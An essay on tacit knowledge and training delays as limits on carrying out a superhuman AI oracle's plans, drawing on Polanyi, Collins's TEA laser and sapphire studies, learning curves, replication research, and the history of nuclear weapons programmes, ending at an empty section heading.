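# Tacit knowledge and training time as limits on carrying out new technical plans

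## Why a correct plan may still have to wait for skilled hands

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice or by working beside someone who already has it, and that written instructions do not convey. Sociologists, economists and historians of technology have used the idea to explain why a laboratory or country with the right documents could still fail to make what others had already made. If an AI far better than any human expert wrote perfect instructions for a new machine or industrial process, how long would people need to learn to carry them out?

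The need for skilled hands matters most for an oracle, an AI that answers questions and proposes plans but leaves people to carry them out. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracles as a way of limiting the danger from a machine more intelligent than its makers, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Researchers still work on similar designs. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes as explaining observations and answering questions with explicit uncertainty instead of pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) places a predictor that pursues no goals inside a larger system, and audited code or people outside the system take the actions.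 All of these designs depend on people when a task is physical and no robot can do it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives an example in which a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. The prediction takes effect quickly because investors already know how to sell shares, whereas the effect of a new engine design depends on how soon people can learn to build the engine.

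Forecasts of AI progress can easily overlook the time needed to train skilled workers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, estimates that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year. This figure multiplies the gains from more chips, better chips and more efficient algorithms. The report notes that the interfaces through which AI acts on the world will also matter greatly, but it does not forecast how those interfaces, including robotics, will develop. Growth in computing power does not by itself shorten an apprenticeship. A better AI adviser might shorten one by explaining things better, but how much depends on what the apprentice lacks.

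### What instructions can carry

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave tacit knowledge its name. His slogan, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes from a later book of his, was that "we can know more than we can tell". Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, store and pass on in words, numbers or drawings. Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" formulated explicitly, according to Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whom Carrigan (2007) quotes in *Learning to build the bomb*. If nobody has yet written the knowledge down, better instructions could remove the delay, but if nobody can, readers will still have something to learn however good the instructions are.

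Polanyi's best-known example is the bicycle. People who ride well usually cannot explain how they keep their balance, and may have a wrong idea of it. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the rule: a rider who tips to one side by an angle α must steer towards that side along a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. Doubling the speed quadruples the radius needed for the same tilt, and doubling the tilt at the same speed halves it. The rule doesn't help a beginner, because nobody can estimate an angle, square a speed and turn the handlebars to match before falling.

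Another of his examples comes closer to the perfect plan. A person wearing spectacles that swap left and right knows that he must swap them back in thought, but still goes about helplessly for days. The instruction is correct and complete, and the wearer lacks only practice in seeing. He eventually learns to see properly without knowing how.

Polanyi thought instructions could help people learn a skill. Someone who has never seen a car can memorize the driving manual, identify the car's parts from the illustrations, then sit at the wheel and try out the operations it describes. With practice, the driver acquires the skill and no longer has to keep the text in mind. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he accepted that motion studies, which identify the elementary movements in a skill, can help in training, but held that a learner who has mastered these movements must still discover how to coordinate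 them. He wrote that medical students struggle for weeks to make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and that a taxonomist needs many years of professional practice to become expert at classifying new insects.

Michael Polanyi held that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since a reader has to understand a text before using it. That may well be true, but it is little help in estimating delays, because a tacit part that every task shares cannot explain why some tasks take an afternoon to learn and others a decade.

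The sociologist Harry Collins drew distinctions that are more useful for this purpose. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- **Relational tacit knowledge** is knowledge that somebody could write down and has not. The person who has it may be keeping a secret, or may not realise that anyone needs telling. Imagine a guest outside a holiday cottage with the right key, whose host forgot to mention that the key turns only while one lifts the handle. One more sentence would let the guest in.
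- **Somatic tacit knowledge** is skill that resides in the body, such as balance or touch. Staying upright on a bicycle is the standard example.
- **Collective tacit knowledge** belongs to a community, and people absorb it by living or working in one. The rules of a language are of this kind, and so is the ability to ride that bicycle through traffic, where a cyclist has to judge whether a driver's wave means "go ahead" or "thank you".

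In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins stressed that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them. Someone who follows a plan and fails therefore cannot tell from the failure alone whether the plan omitted an instruction or they lacked a skill. Collins came to think that much of the tacit knowledge in his best-known case, a laser that scientists could not build from publications alone, had been relational.

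Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle become explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, as far as anyone can now foresee. He gives the example of a master baker, much of whose work machines can do, though they cannot judge how far the finished product may vary and still be acceptable. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, questions both the relational and collective categories. He argues that relational knowledge does not belong in the scheme, because the expert knows it explicitly and the other person is merely ignorant of it. He also argues that if people can detect the cues that show them how to behave in a social setting, somebody could in principle write those cues down and program them into a machine. Taber seems right about relational knowledge as a matter of definition. But a project can still be delayed because an expert left something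 unsaid, and a better adviser could remove that kind of delay most easily.

Collins observed that a robot with fast reactions might ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula, and inferred that this aspect of riding is "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's success with the formula has no bearing on how a human being knows how to ride. This seems to be the point that matters for a workforce. An AI might one day correctly state every rule behind a good weld, but a person who read the rules would still have to practise, so the length of the wait depends on how long that person takes to learn.

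### Training, trial and error, and the learning curve

A project can be late for several reasons that are hard to tell apart from outside. One is training time, which is how long a particular person needs to learn a particular job. The employer can avoid this delay by hiring someone who already has the skill, and redesigning the job to require less skill shortens it. Most people probably mean this kind of delay when they blame tacit knowledge.

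Trial and error causes a separate delay, because nobody, however skilled, yet knows how the new thing behaves. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a case in which both delays occurred together. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, indicates how slowly its vibrations die away, and builders of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material with a very high Q. For about twenty years a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature, while nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷. In the summer of 1998 members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian scientist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the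 group measured a Q above 10⁸.

Checkhov could have put some of what he taught the Glasgow group in a letter. He hung the crystal from a much shorter suspension than theirs, which wasted fewer set-ups. He also pumped air out of the chamber for about half as long before each run, because exploratory runs did not need the best vacuum. But the group's leader told Collins that the main thing they had learned was patience. They had been tempted to accept a value once a morning's runs kept giving the same result, whereas Checkhov would go on for days, changing the settings by tiny amounts, before he believed it. Although he was a master of this measurement, he still needed the runs; his skill made each one quicker and gave him a better idea of when to stop. Once the Glasgow group had the skill, they could use it elsewhere fairly easily. By September 1999 one of them had reportedly repeated the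 measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

A perfect plan, taken literally, already contains the results of the trials, because otherwise its author could not know that it was correct. An AI that wrote one without any experiments would have to predict, from theory and existing data, how a new thing will behave in a particular workshop with particular materials. Perhaps a sufficiently capable system could do that for some machines. For the rest, part of the wait would come before the plan was finished, while someone ran the experiments. If the AI could only answer questions, people would have to run them.

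An organization also learns in a way that no single member does. Between the first unit and the hundredth, managers rearrange the floor, engineers alter the tools, suppliers send better parts and the workers get faster. Economists sum up the result in a learning curve, the fall in labour or cost per unit as the total number of units made rises. The usual formula is:

cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × n^b, with b = log₂(1 − learning rate)

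The learning rate is the percentage fall in unit cost each time total output doubles. Doubling total output, n, multiplies the unit cost by 2^b, so 2^b equals 1 minus the learning rate, and b is log₂(1 − learning rate). At a learning rate of 20 per cent, b is log₂(0.8), or about −0.32. If unit 1 costs 100, unit 2 costs 80, unit 4 costs 64 and unit 8 costs 51.2.

The formula depends on how many units have been built, not on how long they took. A yard that finishes eight ships in one year is at the same point on the curve as a yard that takes ten years. Each further gain also takes more units. In the example, the next fall of a fifth takes eight more units, and the one after that takes sixteen. Good advice could lower the cost of the first unit or make the curve steeper. At a 30 per cent rate, the same four units would cost 100, 70, 49 and 34.3.

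A learning curve shows that cost fell but not why. Workers' growing skill can lower cost, but so can rearranged shop floors and better tools, and economists who reexamined wartime ship data had to ask how much of the improvement came from experience. Learning by doing is the productivity gained from producing, rather than from new equipment or lower quality.

The three delays can overlap, so they do not simply add up. An employer can train welders while builders are still putting up the plant. If the project has to wait a year for test results anyway, halving the training time may not speed it up at all. A claim that a new technology "takes years to learn" is therefore hard to assess without knowing who or what was learning, and whether anything else was holding up the work at the same time.

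### Cases that point in opposite directions

Historical cases support both pessimistic and optimistic views of how much of the wait people can remove, and a fair comparison needs both kinds. In some, good instructions fell short or competent people had trouble passing on what they knew. These include Collins's laser, states' attempts to copy other countries' nuclear weapons work or restart their own after letting it lapse, and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC's transfer of a working manufacturing process to a new workforce in Arizona. Data from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in great numbers during the Second World War, can be used to separate what workers learned from everything else that changed in the yards.

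In other cases, people cut training sharply. Wartime employers redesigned lens grinding and the operation of the calutrons that separated uranium for the American atomic bomb so that beginners could take over the work. Today, software guides beginners through ultrasound scans. Laboratory trials come closest to testing the oracle directly, because they compare beginners in biology who had an AI's help with beginners who had only ordinary sources such as the internet. The last case is a proposal, AI-directed labour, in which an AI watches people do physical work and instructs them continuously. It drops the assumption that all the advice arrives in writing before the work starts.

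These cases are not a random sample. Sociologists tend to study devices that are hard to copy, and crash training programmes draw admirers when they succeed, but the times when somebody reads a manual and the machine works are rarely recorded. The cases are evidence that a certain kind of delay occurs and that certain measures have shortened it, but not of how long it typically lasts. In none of them did the adviser know more than every living expert. The laser is the simplest case to start with because it was a single laboratory device with a published design, and the people who struggled to copy it were trained scientists.

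## A laser that nobody could build from the published papers

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by running them at higher pressure. A gas laser needs an electrical discharge that spreads evenly through the gas, but above a few thousandths of atmospheric pressure the discharge usually collapses into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning. Scientists at a Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by sending the current across the axis of the laser instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable, and by delivering it in pulses too short for an arc to build up. They announced the device as the Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure CO₂ laser, soon shortened to TEA laser.

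In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the ability to build this laser reached Britain. He gave the laboratories pseudonyms, calling the Canadian one Origin. Origin had a working version early in 1968 and a better one by that autumn, but both stayed secret until early 1970. At that point, nobody else had made a gas laser work above about half an atmosphere of pressure.

The laser's equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and most of the money went on mirrors, oscilloscopes and detectors that any laser laboratory would have. Anybody who had built the simpler design before could build another in a few days. A later design, the "double discharge" laser, uses a small first discharge to prepare the gas for the main one. It might take several weeks to build because its electrodes could need complicated machining. These times are a useful baseline because they are for people who already knew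 how to do the work.

### What the successful builders had

In the summer of 1971, about eighteen months after the announcement, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Two were government laboratories, including a defence laboratory he called Grimbledon, and five were university departments. He toured the laboratories and interviewed their members at length, and later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories where the technique had originated. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke, so it was easy to see who had succeeded.

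Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or somebody had moved between the two. He counted twelve main transfers of know-how, four of which involved a longer stay, such as a fellowship or a student placement. One visit was often not enough, and the visitors went home, failed, and then visited or telephoned again.

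Learning from a go-between did not work either. Every laboratory that passed on the technique had a working laser of its own. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, though two failures are weak evidence for a general rule. A course page headed *Collins* quotes his 1985 book *Changing Order* as finding that even a successful builder who spoke freely was unlikely to pass on the ability without extended contact, and sometimes could not pass it on at all.

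The clearest example of what a visitor learned is that one wire had to be short. A circuit diagram shows a line joining the capacitor, which stores the electric charge, to the laser's top electrode. Collins told Physics Today that a reader with only the diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. That lead was so long that its inductance, or opposition to sudden changes in current, kept the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

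Some visitors copied the short lead without knowing why it mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that nobody seems to have had any knowledge about the lead, tacit or otherwise, because the short leads were just a by-product of copying. That seems right, and it makes the case less mysterious. The visitors had picked up a correct dimension, and once somebody knew that the lead had a maximum length, one line of text stating it would have helped a reader just as much.

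The instructions for the electrodes, by contrast, called for more precision than the laser needed. A source laboratory supplied the equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of those lasers worked. Collins estimated that the unsuccessful laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000, all of which it could have avoided by talking to others doing the same work.

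In 1971 nobody could have written complete instructions for building the laser, because the experts did not understand how it worked. One developer told Collins that he had four contradictory theories about it. A scientist at Origin noticed that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant, and said that only previous experience had let him see it. One British group built what they took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it work or explain why it failed, and gave up.

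In a follow-up study, Collins and a colleague named Harrison looked at a scientist who had already built one working TEA laser and wanted a second. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* recounts that he had surprising difficulty even though explicit instructions were available. He had done the job before, so it's hard to say that he lacked the skill. He may have got something right the first time without noticing. If so, a better understanding of the laser would have helped him, but more training wouldn't have.

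### Sapphire and the greased thread

Missing facts and missing skill were also both obstacles when a Glasgow group learned from a Moscow group how to measure the very high Q of sapphire. In the method Collins describes, the experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder five to ten centimetres long in a single loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it, pumps out the air, sets the crystal ringing with an electric field, and times how slowly the ringing dies away. Any energy lost through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the reading too low, and hardly anything can make it too high by accident. A group with a low reading therefore cannot easily tell whether the crystal or the technique is poor.

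Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow all tried to match the Moscow figures. Some Western scientists distrusted those figures, and others could not rule out that the Russians had special crystals, which the Russians apparently did nothing to deny. On his first visit to Glasgow, the Moscow scientist Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind. The Glasgow group spent three weeks testing it with twenty different suspensions and never measured a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to Checkhov, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had told them, so a correct label would have saved them the three weeks.

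The group had not yet seen a high reading, but they kept going because a week of working beside Checkhov had convinced them that he was right. Collins argues that such trust speeds up copying, since people who doubt a result give up sooner. One physicist told him that a helium–neon laser takes so much patience to start that people wouldn't believe it could work unless they already knew it could. An AI adviser would have the same problem if its instructions were correct but failed for the first two months, and its users couldn't tell whether the task was hard or the plan was wrong.

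The best-known detail of the case is the grease, a thin film of fat that reduces friction where the thread touches the crystal. The Moscow team had described this in a book and suggested pork fat, but the Glasgow group had been using steel piano wire and a commercial laboratory grease. Checkhov brought fine Chinese silk thread and showed them two ways to grease it. In the first, he rubbed lard into a thicker thread, wiped most of it off, and hung the crystal from that thread to leave a thin ring of grease. He then rehung the crystal on the fine thread, which sat in the ring. In the second, he ran the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The group found by trial and error that only some people's skin had the right grease, and they began recording in their notebook whose they had used.

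*A little knowledge*, a 2014 *Nature* editorial on know-how that can be passed on only through direct contact, presents this as a mystery that Western scientists solved after years of struggling with lubricants, when they noticed the Russian using grease from his nose. Collins gives a less tidy account, in which Checkhov used lard and skin grease interchangeably, the Russians had already published the need for fat, and the group's leader considered patience most important.

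### How much an instructor could have written down

Collins sorted the knowledge that fails to pass between laboratories into five classes. Most of what the Glasgow group lacked seems to have gone unsaid, though a well-informed instructor could have explained it, more easily for some classes than for others.

*Concealed knowledge* consists of tricks of the trade that people would rather keep to themselves or that journals have no room to print. Someone could clearly write these tricks down, but an AI adviser would have difficulty finding them out, because an unpublished trick is also missing from whatever the AI has read. It would have to work the trick out itself or ask someone who knew it.

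*Mismatched salience* means that the expert and the learner pay attention to different things. The expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to be told, and the learner doesn't know what to ask. Checkhov's short thread is an example. The Glasgow group had made its threads about as long as those planned for a full-scale detector. The Russian book had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a schematic. One added sentence would have made the point clear. An oracle that only answers questions would struggle to help in such cases, while an adviser that asked for photographs of the set-up, or volunteered what usually goes wrong, would do better.

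*Ostensive knowledge* is what people can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel a thing, but not in words, diagrams or photographs. The best example is the amount of grease. A Glasgow scientist whom Collins calls Ericson explained that with too much grease the crystal wobbles, and with too little the thread sticks and slips. When a reading came out slightly low, he judged from the look of the band of grease that there hadn't been quite enough. An instructor could write down those symptoms to help a learner find the right amount, but each attempt would take another run. A film might shorten the search. According to Nature, *The Journal of Visualized Experiments* requires scientists to record their techniques on video for this reason.

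Collins puts the degree of care a task needs in this class too, because there are no exact words for it. As a written substitute, he proposed that authors state how many attempts a result took and how many it still takes. In his invented example, a group needed seventeen months and about 165 day-long runs to get its first result, then about seven two-hour runs for each new sample. A reader with those numbers would know not to give up after a fortnight. An adviser could easily supply such numbers if it had records of other people's attempts.

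*Unrecognized knowledge* is something an expert does correctly without realising that it matters, such as keeping the lead short in the TEA laser. A visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. Even a willing instructor cannot write down such a detail without knowing that it matters. But inductance was textbook physics in 1970, and an adviser who understood electrical discharges better than the builders did might have seen from the design alone that the length of the lead was critical. This is probably where an AI that surpassed human experts could save the most time, though how much would depend on how often it could predict such things without experiments.

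Researchers who automate the reproduction of scientific papers have built a similar idea into software. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) defines tacit knowledge as the decisions that a reader cannot work out from a paper alone but can recover with more resources, such as the code of related papers and the usual practice of the field. Some of these decisions become clear only when somebody runs the program and studies the result. A program may take minutes to run, but the vacuum chamber in which a sapphire crystal hung took more than an hour to pump down, even by Checkhov's quicker method.

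The last class, *uncognized or uncognizable knowledge*, covers abilities such as forming correct sentences in one's native language without knowing how. Collins thought the Glasgow group did not need to learn any of this from Moscow, because both groups already shared a broad language of science. The laser builders, all working scientists, also shared this language. Neither case shows how long a beginner would take to reach these scientists' starting point.

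### How far to trust the evidence

The laser study is small, and Collins did not present it as typical. He wrote that the field was probably unusually suitable for illustrating his argument, because it was new and few scientists would have learned the relevant skills in their training. He found laboratories by asking each one for the names of others, which could have missed a loner who had built a laser from the journals. To check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked at applications for research grants, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. These checks turned up no new laboratories, but they found only three, four and one, respectively, of the seven he already knew about. If the checks were independent, and a loner was as easy to find as the known laboratories, the chance that at least one check would have found him is 1 − (4/7 ×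 3/7 × 6/7), or about 79 per cent.

More importantly, a laboratory that can telephone a successful builder will usually do so. Collins reported several failures from written sources alone but did not count them, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. The early literature was also poor. Collins had no doubt that the first articles were meant to claim priority and did little else, and some of the scientists he interviewed thought them more misleading than helpful. A member of Origin said that a published article always contains enough to prove that the authors did the work but never enough to let anyone else do it. Nearly fifty years later, however, Collins told Physics Today that the journals had contained "very good information" about how to build the laser. His 1974 account is much closer to the events and deserves more weight. If it is right, the failures show that people could not build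 the laser from thin instructions, but they are much weaker evidence that full instructions would also have failed.

Collins did find a fuller set of instructions in a later article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments*, which gave scale drawings, photographs, part numbers, and directions for making a special cutting tool. An American university laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call, its members decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have an outside firm machine them. The result was still unknown when Collins published. Even the best written instructions of the time left questions open, but these questions were specific and the authors could answer them by telephone.

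Secrecy and rivalry also explain part of the delay. Nobody told Collins they had been refused a visit outright, but hosts showed only part of the apparatus or answered questions without volunteering anything. One said that he had always told the truth "but not the whole truth". Small university groups feared that larger ones would take their ideas. Collins thought Grimbledon helped the others because it was too far ahead to feel threatened. When he told laboratories about others doing the same work, they made no new contacts. An adviser with no stake in the competition might remove the delays caused by this reluctance to talk, if it had the information.

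Scarce parts are a weaker explanation. The laser used ordinary equipment, apart from the electrodes. In the sapphire case the silk thread did come from Russia, but Glasgow got a similar result from an American-grown sample, which showed that the suspicion about special crystals was wrong. A visit from Moscow was not the only way to succeed either. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently reproduced the Russian results using tungsten wire. Collins attributes "at least some" of the twenty years' delay to missing tacit knowledge. Glasgow got its first high reading about one year after its first visit to Moscow.

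Laboratories could also avoid needing the skill by buying a laser. Origin and another North American laboratory had sold patent rights to two Canadian firms, which were already manufacturing TEA lasers when Collins wrote, and one British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build one. In 1974 the physicist P.N.D. Maggs, at Essex University, took on building a more stable TEA laser for delivery to Edinburgh. In notes on his paper *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system* (1976), Maggs recalls trying to bring together all the knowledge and experience of TEA laser design then available. His work suggests that within about four years of the announcement, builders had accumulated enough understanding for one person to design for reliability. It does not show that a stranger could by then have built a laser from the journals, since Maggs was finishing a doctorate at a university where he had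 people to ask.

*Replication After Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2025; printed in *Social Studies of Science*, June 2026) examined whether Collins's observations still hold in a different science. The team followed sixteen Dutch-funded attempts to repeat well-known studies, mostly in psychology. They interviewed all sixteen lead researchers and about twenty colleagues, and observed six of the projects. Many of the researchers had expected that following the original procedure would be enough, but in practice many had to consult the original authors. One of them, whom the study calls Celine, thought the paper she was repeating was good, yet said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors. A laboratory manager on several large joint projects found that even new protocols written for other laboratories to follow needed clarifying by e-mail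 or video call.

The replicators mostly lacked details that an informed person could supply from a distance, but the people who ran the experiments needed practice. One assistant had to learn to be "strict and cold" to put participants under stress, which she did by copying her supervisor and practising. Another was advised to practise on a roommate with the eye tracker, a device that records where a person is looking, until she had a feel for it.

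When a result failed to appear, the psychologists, unlike the laser builders, often could not tell whether they had made a mistake or the original finding had been a fluke. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. Scientists can judge whether an experiment was done properly only if they know what it should have found, and they can learn that only from a properly done experiment. Many of the teams agreed in advance what would count as success, but some still argued afterwards about how to describe their results. A team following a superhuman adviser's plan for something nobody has made before could have the same problem if the product lacks an obvious test like the laser's smoking wall. The adviser would then need to explain how to recognise success as well as how to achieve it.

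## Nuclear weapons work: copying it, losing it and restarting it

British scientists who failed to build the TEA laser could go and look at one that worked. Governments that wanted nuclear weapons rarely had that option, although some had very good documents. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the University of Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi used the history of these programmes to examine how far documents alone can take a competent team. They argued that nuclear weapons work also depends heavily on tacit knowledge, so if designers stopped and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been "uninvented".

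MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines*. The article draws on the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, and what historians know about other countries' programmes. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, but these included how designers learn their trade and how many people have mastered it.

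### A laboratory planned for 43 people

In 1942 the physicists planning Los Alamos thought that once factories had produced the nuclear material, turning it into a bomb would be a small job. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn John Manley planned for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only slightly. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because the work would be too easy. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, nearly eighty times the 38 scientists and assistants in Manley's plan.

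A lack of skill explains only part of that growth. Los Alamos also took on work that others could have done near the reactors. In 1944 new measurements forced it to abandon a planned weapon, and Oppenheimer came close to resigning. That crisis came from a previously unknown fact of nature, which training could not have revealed. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that many of the hardest problems were practical engineering problems, too varied for any small group to have solved them all.

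Los Alamos recruited some of the skill it needed from unrelated fields. It hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were used to handling very small samples. Some of the calculations needed very little skill. A group of women, most of them married to the scientists, did huge amounts of arithmetic on mechanical calculators, with one woman adding, another multiplying and so on. Arithmetic is explicit knowledge, so the laboratory could easily divide it among people who did not know the physics.

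### The textbook that a designer could not write

By the 1990s the American laboratories had put as much of their knowledge as they could into computer programs, some a million lines long. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs were still approximations. The designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy of an explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests served mainly to check the scientists' understanding, rather than to try out a particular weapon.

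Designers covered the remaining gap with what they called judgement, a feel for what will work and which parts of a program to trust. One of them tried to write everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". He seems to have meant that the subject kept changing, not that it couldn't be put into words. An AI adviser could revise such a textbook every day, but it would have more trouble with judgement, which the designers said builds up over years of comparing theory, programs, factory practice and test results.

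New designers with a background in relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. They learned as apprentices, taking their interpretations to senior colleagues for review. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, while another thought there were about seventy. Designers competed fiercely for tests, and one at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full nuclear test. New designers may therefore have spent some of those ten years waiting to have their own ideas tested. If so, more frequent tests would have shortened the training more than better teaching would have.

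The designers had a motive to stress their own importance, because governments were then considering a complete ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this, but point out that neither the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, denied the role of tacit knowledge. This answer is reasonable, but all these people had learned the trade in the same few institutions. Most of the interviewees had also worked on highly refined weapons that left little margin for error, so ten years may be too high a figure for simpler ones.

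### Copies that took longer than the original

Other countries' programmes come closer to a test of what documents can do. Every later programme began with the knowledge that a bomb was possible, and two of them began by trying to copy an American design. The dates and staff numbers here come from MacKenzie and Spinardi:

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | About 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos |
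| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 70 requested for the design centre; many times that needed |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than 1,000 on weapons by early 1952 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | More than 750 in 1957; about three times that two years later |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Several hundred thousand across the whole effort |

The staff figures count different things, so they can't be used to compare how efficiently the programmes used people. France's figure leaves out the people who produced its plutonium, while China's includes tens of thousands of peasants with basic training in finding and refining uranium. India took about ten years to carry out its first test, and South Africa took about eight to build a weapon.

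The Soviet team had the best documents. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, had supplied a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb. Stalin gave the project the highest priority. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he wanted so many. He later said that Fuchs's material had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his staff had to do the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. But the documents gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once, which probably saved staff and money more than time.

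Britain had documents and also more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as members of its wartime mission. Afterwards they helped write a manual from memory. They could list the components clearly, but none of them had worked on every part of the project, and they often did not know how to make what they could describe. Some of Britain's other delays had little to do with skill. An American law of 1946 ended the collaboration, so British staff had to repeat experiments because they were no longer allowed to see the results. Other parts of the British government were slow to release skilled workers, and the country had less to spend on producing the nuclear material.

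British planners also underestimated how many people the work would need. A plan of November 1944 allowed for fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The planners could have learned from Los Alamos, which was already very large by late 1944, though the task may also have grown after 1944.

None of these figures gives the time that design work alone would take, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, a huge industrial undertaking, and the pace depended on how much its government wanted the bomb. The four or five years of the Soviet and British copies therefore include a good deal of ordinary construction. These times can show that good documents did not make a programme faster than the original, but not how much of the time was spent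 learning.

Livermore's case avoids part of this problem because the laboratory could draw on the existing American stock of nuclear material. It opened in September 1952, and staff with the right security clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written down. But only a small minority of the staff had designed a weapon before, and the rivalry between the two laboratories made it hard to work together in person. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the first left its test tower standing. A test in April 1954 released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after the laboratory opened.

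Livermore is weaker evidence than it first appears, because its leaders chose not to copy Los Alamos. Its staff had full access to the documents but little experience, and they were trying something new. A cautious copy might have worked sooner. The first tests in other countries all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as a point against their argument. But those countries had prepared for years, while Livermore held its first test about seven months after opening.

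The move from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, by contrast, took most later countries less time than it had taken the United States. The United States needed seven years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, China three and France eight. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed seemed more confident that explicit knowledge was enough for this step. Each country also had a trained organization that had already completed one weapon, and both factors probably made the second step faster.

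### What "uninvented" would mean

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article published fifty years after Hiroshima, Mackenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Most people assume they can't be, because the physics is in textbooks, but the article argued that a country also needs skills held by people. If those people die without passing the skills on, a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again. In their academic article, they suggested that a gap of perhaps two generations might be enough for this to happen.

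They gave several reasons for caution. A future team would know that the weapons had once worked, and so roughly how hard the task is. It could also bring in skills from civilian nuclear power and other military technology, and a cruder weapon might need less expertise. In the table, teams with little or no contact with earlier designers still succeeded, in four to nine years, compared with three for the original. These dates suggest that "uninventing" the weapons by losing the people who can design them would probably delay a determined government by years, but would not put the weapons out of reach. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as just one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside taking apart its materials and institutions.

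### Where the skill lies

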